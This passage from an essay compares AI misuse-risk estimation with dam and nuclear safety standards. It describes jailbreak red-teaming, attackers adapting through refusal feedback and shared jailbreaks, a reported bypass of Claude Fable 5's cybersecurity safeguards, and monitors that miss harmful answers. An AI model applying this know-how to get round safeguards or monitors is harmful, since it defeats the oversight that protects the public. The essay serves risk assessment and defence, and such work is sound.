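**x + y − xy**

Here that comes to about 1%, almost all of it from the doubt about the claimed rate. Some engineers had reasoned that 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000 made it safe to treat a rate of one in 1,000 as certain. By this formula, they would need slightly more than 99.9% confidence in the one-in-100,000 rate.

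Testing helps a great deal, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a safeguard fails no more than once in a million queries. Before any tests, the worst-case chance of failure on the next query is about 10%. After 10,000 clean tests, it is about one in 200,000. The least favourable prior now assigns the remaining 10% probability to a failure rate of about one in 10,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the safeguard had a fair chance of passing every test. If the assessor had been only 50% sure at the start, the worst-case chance after the same tests would be about one in 35,000. The method limits how much an assessor has to assume, but the result still depends heavily on those assumptions.

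If the same assessor sees a single failure, the worst-case chance that future queries succeed drops to zero, however many clean tests surround it. The assessor never ruled out that the entire 90% belonged to a perfect system, and the failure shows that the system isn't perfect. That leaves only the 10% about which the assessor said nothing. Salako and Muhammad say this result is not too conservative, since it reflects how little the assessor was willing to assert. An assessor with good evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect can avoid this result by saying so.

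They also calculated how many demands a system must handle before an assessor can be about 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. They compared a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, with the least favourable prior that gives the same probability to each of a few broad ranges of failure rates.

| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, least favourable prior |
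|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When no failures are observed, a cautious prior requires ten times as much testing. The least favourable prior also depends on the question, so a prior that is cautious about the next 46 demands may not be cautious about the next 1,000.

After a failure, a developer can fix the fault and restart the count from zero, or keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Earlier research that Salako and Muhammad describe found the second option more conservative. A company that patches a jailbreak and then reports only the clean tests since the patch is choosing the less conservative option.

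The attraction of this method for someone who favours fixed standards is that its worst case responds to evidence. The worst-case failure rate falls with every clean test, whereas a PMP estimate does not fall when another decade passes without a great storm.

### Errors in the calculation itself

All of this assumes that the reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability if the expert's argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

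**P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)**

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, this possibility adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

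A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Errors also occur when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a blast of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

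An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. But a reported risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more, so allowing for mistakes raises a very small estimate. For the same reason, a developer gains little by refining its forecast past a certain point. In the example, cutting the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion only halves the total. Checking the argument would lower the total more. If a second, independent argument supported the same conclusion and also had a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are wrong would be one in a million.

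A worst-case bound can also rest on a flawed argument. Ord and colleagues say that conservative estimates are not enough, because extreme input values do not protect against a wrong theory or a slip in the arithmetic. Storms have exceeded PMP estimates for this reason. Claiming that something is impossible sets the first part of the formula to zero but does not change the second. For example, an AI developer might conclude that its model could not help anyone build a weapon even with the safeguards off. If there is a 5% chance that its testers failed to draw out some dangerous ability, and a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe if they did, the risk is still one in 2,000 a year.

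A capability bound may still have fewer steps that could go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall. Forecasting an AI failure rate also takes many steps, from sampling the queries to fitting the tail, while a capability bound depends mostly on one, the elicitation. But elicitation is unusually error-prone, so it is hard to say in general which argument is more reliable.

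### When the judge misses harm

No human can read three million answers, so AI testers usually have another model judge which ones are harmful. The figure that Bishop and colleagues give for clean tests assumes a perfect "oracle", a judge that never makes a mistake. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers at random, three million apparently clean tests give an upper limit of two in a million instead of one. Doubling the number of apparently clean tests brings the limit back to one in a million.

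The problem is much worse if the judge misses the same thing every time. A judge that does not recognise a dangerous laboratory shortcut will pass every answer that contains it, and a billion more tests would not reveal the problem. A developer can check the judge on answers that experts already know to be harmful. If the judge flags all of 300 such answers, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1%, but only for the kinds of harm that the experts thought to include.

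Tests that miss even a small share of real queries can greatly understate the failure rate. Suppose the tests represent 99.9% of what people will ask and show a failure rate of one in a million. If the model fails 1% of the time on the remaining 0.1%, those queries add ten failures per million queries overall, and the true rate is about 11 times what the tests showed. Nobody can correct for this without some idea of how large the untested part is.

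### Events that nobody has listed

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes a broader version of this complaint. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from early 2025. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and described how they would test for each one. According to the paper, none estimated the chance that its list was incomplete, and none properly allowed for tests that miss a dangerous ability.

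Meta's framework covered a catastrophe only if the company could trace how the model would cause it and simulate part of that path. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is not a valid reason to leave a danger out, and that an assessment should show poor understanding as high uncertainty. This seems right, because a company can include a danger in its assessment even if it has no good test for it.

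They want companies to publish a number for it, and suggest that even "5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would be better than silence. Nobody could check that 5%, which is a serious weakness. But a company that believed it could not also claim, based on its tests, that the total risk was one in a million.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the number of possible catastrophes that nobody has imagined. It separates these from catastrophes that have already happened and those that someone has imagined. One team would write detailed scenarios, a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one is, and then they would repeat the exercise. The method is modeled on a US government request that asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at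 a named street corner in Atlanta, with details down to the wind speed. In one of the paper's own scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway.

In their mathematics, an analyst who does not speculate in this way underestimates the expected loss from each imagined kind of event by:

**(1 − π) × yearly frequency × average loss**

Here π is the chance that the analyst would have noticed the danger anyway. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance and 1,000 deaths causes ten expected deaths a year, so an analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it leaves out seven of them on average. The underwriters' figures are also guesses, with no real events to check them against. Carpenter and colleagues concede that speculation can never remove everything from the third group, and that people who speculate a lot may become overconfident about what remains.

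A developer could roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing by having two teams write lists independently. If each team lists 40 scenarios and 30 appear on both lists, a standard method for counting wildlife gives a total of 40 × 40 ÷ 30, or about 53. The teams have found 50 between them, so about three are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious scenarios and miss the strange ones.

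Neither a worst-case bound nor a fitted curve can account for an event nobody has imagined, though defenders of bounds sometimes cite such events as an argument for their side. A worst case is only the worst item on a list. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered biology and hacking, so its bound doesn't apply to a third kind of harm that nobody tested. The storm catalogue has the same gap. A measure that works whatever the danger turns out to be does protect against unlisted events. For example, keeping the weights private lets the company withdraw the model. A developer can adopt such a measure without a bound or a forecast.

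### Checking forecasts against real use

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method of estimating risk by using it to predict how often smaller, more common disasters happen, then comparing those predictions with the record. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this because they can handle so many queries. At a billion queries a day, a forecast failure rate of one in 100 million implies about 300 failures a month. If a company wrote down this forecast before release and then found 3,000 a month, it would know within weeks that its method was wrong. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on deployments of at most 90,000 queries, so real traffic could test forecasts at a scale several orders of magnitude larger.

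The hard part is finding the failures, since the monitors that search the traffic may miss the same answers the safeguards missed. Reading conversations at random is too slow, because even 30,000 without a failure would show only that the rate is below one in 10,000. A company could instead mix harmful exchanges written by experts into the real traffic and count how many its monitors catch. If they caught 60%, the company could divide the number of real failures they found by 0.6 to estimate the total, at least for harms like the planted ones.

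A record comparing forecasts with observed failures could provide good evidence about the failure rate per query, but not about how often a leaked answer leads to an attack. It would be most useful if companies published forecasts for several levels of severity, because accurate forecasts of minor harms are weaker evidence that forecasts about weapons will be accurate. If forecasts from a few thousand tests were consistently within a factor of ten of the counts from billions of queries, developers would have good reason to extrapolate. But if most of the serious failures were of kinds nobody had tested for, fitting a better curve to the test results would not fix the forecasts.

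## Attackers adapt and storms do not

A record of past forecasts is a good guide only if next year's attempts at misuse resemble this year's. Hydrologists have a mild form of this problem, because a warming climate slowly changes the odds of a flood. But where a storm hits and how heavy it is do not depend on the strength of the dams, whereas someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can search for the weakest safeguard, exploit it repeatedly, and tell other people about it.

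### How attackers change the failure rate

The failure rate per query is an average over many kinds of query:

**failure rate = sum, over all kinds of query, of (share of queries × chance of a harmful answer)**

A developer can measure the chance of a harmful answer for each kind of query it thinks to test, but each kind's share of queries in actual use depends on who is asking. Attackers deliberately cause distribution shift, a difference between the mix of queries in testing and the mix in use.

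Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a dangerous request. One of them works half the time and the others never work. A tester who uses all of them equally often will correctly measure a failure rate of one in 2,000. An attacker who tries each phrasing up to twice has a 75% chance of finding the one that works. Once they find it, they can expect half of their requests to succeed, which is a thousand times the measured rate.

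The straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues is less exposed to this problem than a simple average, but it leaves out what attackers learn from a refusal. A thief guessing a four-digit lock code may need 10,000 tries without feedback, but at most 40 if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right. The exposure formula assumes that tries are independent, so it applies only when the thief gets no feedback.

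Some evidence suggests that feedback helps attackers against current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks on the two models with 7,826 harmful requests. It found that the models stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, and that most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted as they went.

When attackers share their methods, a safeguard's failures are no longer independent. Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of finding a way past a safeguard. If they work alone and keep quiet, on average one gets through. If the first to succeed tells all the others, there is a 63% chance that somebody succeeds and all 100 get through, for an average of 63. A storm that hits several dams at once makes their failures cluster. A shared jailbreak also raises the average number of failures, and it may attract people who would not otherwise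 have tried.

### The dispute over bioterrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about much the same thing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security finished assessing the risk from 28 biological agents. It used event trees, as dam engineers do. Some of the branches were terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts gave each choice a probability.

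A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in 2008 in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The committee found mathematical mistakes and far more detail than the data could support. It also objected to treating an intelligent adversary's decisions as random events, and advised the department not to use the assessment in its existing form.

In an invented example, experts think terrorists have a 60% chance of choosing agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 40% chance of choosing agent B, which would kill 800. The expected toll of an attack is 920. The government then stockpiles a treatment that cuts the deaths from A to 100. If the probabilities stayed fixed, the expected toll would fall to 380, a saving of 540 lives. But if the terrorists hear about the stockpile, they will switch to B and kill 800, which reduces the saving to 120.

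Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attack probabilities can mislead even if they come from unbiased, well-calibrated experts, because the attacker may know things that the experts do not. Suppose each of 50 sites independently has a 10% chance of having a broken alarm, and an attack succeeds only where the alarm is broken. An expert would be right to give an attack on a randomly chosen site a 10% chance of success. But an attacker who scouts the sites first has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one broken alarm, and will attack there. Brown and Cox wanted defenders to choose measures that work across the different probabilities an attacker might act on.

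Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in a 2010 reply to the National Research Council, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. Models of an attacker's decisions need assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, and these may be as doubtful as the probabilities they replace. An analyst can also ask the experts for new probabilities after each change in the defences, which would have caught the switch from A to B.

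These are fair replies, and a government with a limited budget has to compare threats somehow. But the critics seem to be right about fixed probabilities when the question is how much a new defence will help, which is what an AI developer asks about its safeguards. The example safety case for misuse holds the number of attempts each year constant, so it cannot represent people who give up on one model and move to another. They could move to an open-weight model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that these were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models. If a company's better safeguards send half its attackers to an open model, its own records will show a larger improvement than the public gets.

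### The design basis threat

Nuclear security's counterpart to the PMF for dams is the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. For US power plants, the public version describes well-trained people who are willing to kill and to die, may have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their weapons are secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests whether the guards can stop such a group.

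As with the PMF, the plant's owner does not have to estimate how often such an attacker will come. The standard does not require US plants to defend themselves against a foreign state at war with the country, because that is the military's job, and regulators left the deliberate crash of a large aircraft out of the threat that guards must defeat.

The federal nuclear regulator sets the security standard for nuclear power plants, drawing on intelligence about what terrorists can do. In a 2006 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the regulator's staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the standard after the industry objected. The auditors said this made the standard appear to depend partly on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on the threat alone.

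A design basis threat becomes outdated when attackers do something new. The regulator added vehicle bombs in 1994, after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, and strengthened the standard again in 2003, after the attacks of 2001. PMP estimates also rise after a surprising storm. But publishing a PMF does not affect later storms, whereas attackers could learn from a published design basis threat how many people they would need. Keeping the threat secret prevents this but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the standard is strict enough.

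No public authority sets an equivalent for AI. OpenAI chose a well-funded attacker for its gpt-oss study, and the example safety case for misuse considers only novices. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but a company that picks its own attacker can pick one it can beat. A regulator could specify the attacker's skill, time, money and number of accounts, and require that such an attacker fail. Without an agreed attacker, a company and a government can look at the same jailbreak and reach opposite conclusions, as happened in June 2026.

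### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners, but adds strong safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Other outside testers had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Anthropic said at the time that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

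If each of the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak were an independent test, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that finding one takes more than about 333 hours on average. If the true average were 333 hours, 10,000 people who each spent an hour on the problem after release would find about 30. The hours are not independent or equal, though, as the institute's quick progress suggests.

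Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced that they had got past Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest held only general information from public sources. The company held that a true jailbreak had to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

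The government acted on a different report. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of the cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary.

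On June 12 the Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic would need approval before any foreign national could use them, including its own employees in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality, so by about ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

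Accounts of that day differ. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without giving details of the threat.

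### Whether it was a jailbreak

The two sides mostly agreed about what the Amazon researchers had obtained but disagreed about what it meant. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration saw the bypass itself as the danger. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts saying that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass.

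Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said that applying such grounds for a recall to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report, because defenders need this kind of help.

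Later tests supported Anthropic's factual claims. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it conducted the review with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned the next day.

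The government's reasoning has some merit as a worst-case argument. A bypass that yields something harmless today still shows that the safeguard can fail, and someone may find a similar bypass that yields something more dangerous. But the same reasoning applies to every model on sale, since nobody has built one that resists all jailbreaks. A standard that no model can meet does not help a regulator distinguish dangerous releases from acceptable ones.

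Anthropic's defence depends on which requests the jailbreaks let through. Its classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A *minor* jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, a *narrow harmful* one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

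The safety margin is like the extra height that engineers add to a dam above the design flood, except that an attacker can explore it. A person who gets into the margin learns something about where the classifier's boundary lies. If Anthropic notices, it can learn from the same event and move the boundary.

It did so here by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The 99% is a per-query block rate for one known technique. It is good evidence that the classifier stops that technique, but very weak evidence about the next one, because a competent attacker will stop using a technique that no longer works. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both were extremely strong.

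### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. After the redeployment, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

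| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

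If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it.

The scale reflects attackers' behavior better than a failure rate alone. A technique scores as more severe once someone posts it online, even though the model has not changed, and a broad technique scores higher because people can reuse it. Anyone who knows the score can also see how a company arrived at it.

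The scale's weak point is its first criterion, which depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that does so now would score zero because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for a flaw that companies have had years to repair, but less sense if the baseline moves only because rival models have become equally dangerous. The comparison of gpt-oss with other open models had the same weakness. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding added nothing to what other models offered, so it would presumably be CJS-0. The administration might reply that Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and that a score of zero on one criterion should not end the inquiry.

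### Expert hours

A test that measures how long skilled people need to break a safeguard partly avoids the problem of unrepresentative queries, because the testers choose their own queries and learn from their failures. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. Protection also varied by type of request, with jailbreaks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

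Seven hours will stop most curious users but not an organised group, which could pay an expert for a day. Another fortyfold improvement would raise the time to 280 hours, or seven working weeks, during which an attacker would have to stay unnoticed.

Some differences between the institute's testers and typical attackers make the safeguards look weaker than they are. In 2025 OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and the ability to switch off some protections during testing, none of which a criminal has. Testing can also make safeguards look stronger than they are, because a public model faces far more people than any test team can employ, for far longer.

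Measurements in expert hours can also become outdated when somebody invents a better tool. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer can do the searching, the cost of computing and the number of queries become the useful measures, and an earlier figure of seven expert hours is no longer very informative. Flood records have no equivalent. In November 2026 the institute also warned that the choice of attack can make tests of monitors, the systems that watch a model for bad behaviour, misleading. If the tester picks a weak attack, the monitor will appear reliable.

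### Attackers can run out of money or get caught

Attackers still have limited time and money, make mistakes, and have to send their queries to a company that can watch them. The risk of arrest can also deter them, so in this respect the developer is better placed than the dam engineer, who cannot deter a storm.

OpenAI relies on this in its safeguards for GPT-5.6. It is less worried about one harmful answer getting past one layer because it expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals and bans would disrupt. In an early test, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers wrote for six tasks representing new biological threats. If the safeguards caught each prompt independently with that probability, an attacker who needed ten such answers would have to send about 154 prompts on average, and about 144 of them would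 be caught. An attacker who needed only one answer would still have about 14 prompts caught.

This seems to be the best reply to the argument from adaptation, because attackers who keep trying set off more alarms. But most of the alarms come from the search for a jailbreak, so someone who gets a working universal jailbreak from another person may set off none. The reply therefore works well only against people who act alone. A developer needs to find shared jailbreaks early and connect queries from different accounts. The reply fails entirely for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor the copies.

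Monitoring also narrows the gap between tests and real use, because a developer can see the queries that attackers send and add them to its tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that monitoring a user over time can reveal an attacker whose individual prompts look innocent, though this is hard to do without flagging honest researchers. It also describes staged deployment, in which a company first releases a model to a small group and monitors it closely. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models as capable as Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks, and is setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

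Defenders adapt too. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and it reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts failures by almost four-fifths. But a model trained to resist known jailbreaks should do well on tests built from them, so the improvement against new ones is probably smaller.

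### How well past attempts predict future ones

Experiments could measure how fast attackers' learning makes a forecast obsolete. On the day of release, a developer could freeze a copy of a model and its safeguards and record a forecast, based on existing tests, of how often attacks on the copy will succeed. Over the following year, testers would try each newly discovered technique on the copy. Its safeguards never change, so any rise in the success rate must come from what attackers have learned. With a forecast of 1%, the old tests would have been a good guide if new techniques succeeded 2% of the time a year later, but not if they succeeded 40% of the time.

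Running the same techniques against the live, updated model would show whether the defenders were keeping up. One comparison would prove little, because attackers may make no progress for months and then a great deal in a week. Results from five or ten releases, some from before a major new attack method and some from after, would be much more informative. Developers could publish the success rates without publishing the techniques.

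It would also help to know whether testers think of the same techniques as real attackers. A company could list the attack techniques it finds in its traffic and count how many its testers had already discovered. If they had discovered 45 out of 50, their results would deserve a good deal of trust, but if they had discovered only five, the tests would mainly measure the testers' own habits. The list would leave out techniques that the company's monitors miss, so the company would have to treat the share its testers had discovered as an upper estimate.

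For cyberattacks, this evidence could accumulate within a year or two, because attempts are common. For biological weapons, there may be too few real attempts to count, so developers would have to assume that people seeking a pathogen search for weaknesses in much the same way as people trying to hack a bank. That assumption may be wrong, because a group planning one attack has less reason to share a jailbreak than criminals who sell them, and more reason to wait until it has one that nobody is watching for.

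## What failure rate is tolerable, and what caution costs

A developer that knew exactly how often attackers would succeed would still have to decide whether that was too often. Fitting a curve doesn't answer that question, and people who set a worst-case bound answer it only implicitly, when they choose which storms or attackers to ignore.

The National Academies did not set an annual exceedance probability (AEP) in their new definition of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), calling the choice a "challenging societal question". But they warned against an AEP of 10^-4, because at that level the more than 16,000 high-hazard dams in the US would suffer roughly two catastrophic failures a year, which they thought society would probably not accept.

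| AEP at every dam | Expected failures among 16,000 dams |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | One every 6 years |
| 1 in a million | One every 63 years |
| 1 in 10 million | One every 625 years |

These figures assume that any flood above the design flood destroys the dam. Current PMP estimates have AEPs between those in the first and last rows, so the country may already be tolerating any of these failure rates. Failures of this kind have been rare, which suggests the first row is too pessimistic.

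### The Bureau of Reclamation's line

The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) tell engineers to estimate each dam's yearly chance of failure from all causes and the expected number of deaths a year, added up over every way the dam could fail. The engineers then plot the dam on a chart and see whether it lies above a line. The higher above the line it is, the stronger the case for spending money on it.

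| Deaths if the dam fails | Yearly chance of failure at the line | Expected deaths a year at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies however few people live downstream. The bureau justifies it by comparing it with the average American's risk of dying from any cause, which was about 0.9% in 2019, or 90 times as high. By that comparison, living below a dam at the limit adds little to a person's risk. But the same dam adds proportionally much more to a child's risk, because older people account for most of that 0.9% and a child's ordinary risk of dying is far lower.

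Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the line falls as the death toll rises, which keeps the expected deaths constant. It stops falling at 1 in a million. The bureau's reasons are that reducing even smaller risks is uneconomic and that very safe dams would otherwise compete with more dangerous ones for money.

An AI developer should be wary of copying that floor. It would allow a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. That is one expected death a year, a thousand times what the sloping part of the line allows. The bureau partly makes up for this by asking for extra scrutiny of any dam whose failure could cause extreme loss of life.

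The line is only a guide. Engineers write a "dam safety case" that weighs the estimate against the dam's design and condition, and it may recommend no work on a dam above the line or some work on one below it. If they have little confidence in the estimate, they should usually try to improve it before building anything. When they estimate deaths, the bureau wants best guesses with wide ranges rather than deliberately cautious assumptions. The example safety case for AI misuse instead lets developers choose assumptions that overstate the risk.

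### As low as reasonably practicable

A dam below the line may still have risks that would be cheap to remove. Many industries address these by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a rule that comes from British health and safety law of 1974. Under the usual test, an operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

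Regulators often combine the ALARP rule with two fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. ALARP applies between the two.

The Bureau of Reclamation applies the rule everywhere on its chart. Its example of disproportionate work is rebuilding an entire spillway to cut a dam's annual chance of failure from 2 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million. Even if a failure would kill 10,000 people, the new spillway would save an average of one life every thousand years.

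Critics of ALARP think it is vague and can lead to harmful risk aversion. The bureau admits that teams will differ on what is practicable. The rule still seems useful for AI, because some sensible precautions take little effort but have no measurable effect on a forecast. One example is regularly checking that a company's classifiers are switched on.

### Risk thresholds for AI

AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which name abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, rather than risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold might require, for example, that a model not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who distinguish the two kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), found no AI company that appeared to have a clear risk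 threshold at the time.

They recommend that companies set the risk threshold first and use it to choose the capability thresholds. A company would model how a dangerous capability could lead to deaths, then work out how capable a model could become before the risk exceeded the threshold. Tests of capability are much more reliable than estimates of risk, so they want companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions and to let the risk threshold inform decisions without determining them.

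This order commits the company to a number before it sees the results, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate instead. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack without judging the total. Neither would have much effect if the company could choose its assessors freely.

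Tolerable failure rates differ too much between industries to simply copy one for AI. One survey found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from each other, and few have worked out whether an activity's benefits justify its risks. Maritime regulators did try, by calculating how much revenue aviation earns per death and applying the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more than the company that helped make it ever earns from it.

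The total risk a limit allows also depends on whether it applies to each hazard separately or to all of them combined. US rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI company that sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 separately for biological, chemical and cyber catastrophes has accepted a total of 3 in 10,000. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months of release would leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

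### What the European code requires

The European Union has gone furthest in making AI companies say how much risk they consider acceptable. Its AI Act places binding duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

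The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to define measurable tiers for the main kinds of risk, based on what models can do, with at least one tier beyond its current model's capabilities. The company must justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it.

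The company must also include a safety margin. (Anthropic uses the same term for the harmless requests its classifiers block.) The margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements made after the tests, and safeguards that attackers get around or switch off. These are the main weaknesses of a capability bound, and OpenAI's gpt-oss study made no numerical allowance for tests that understate abilities. The code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

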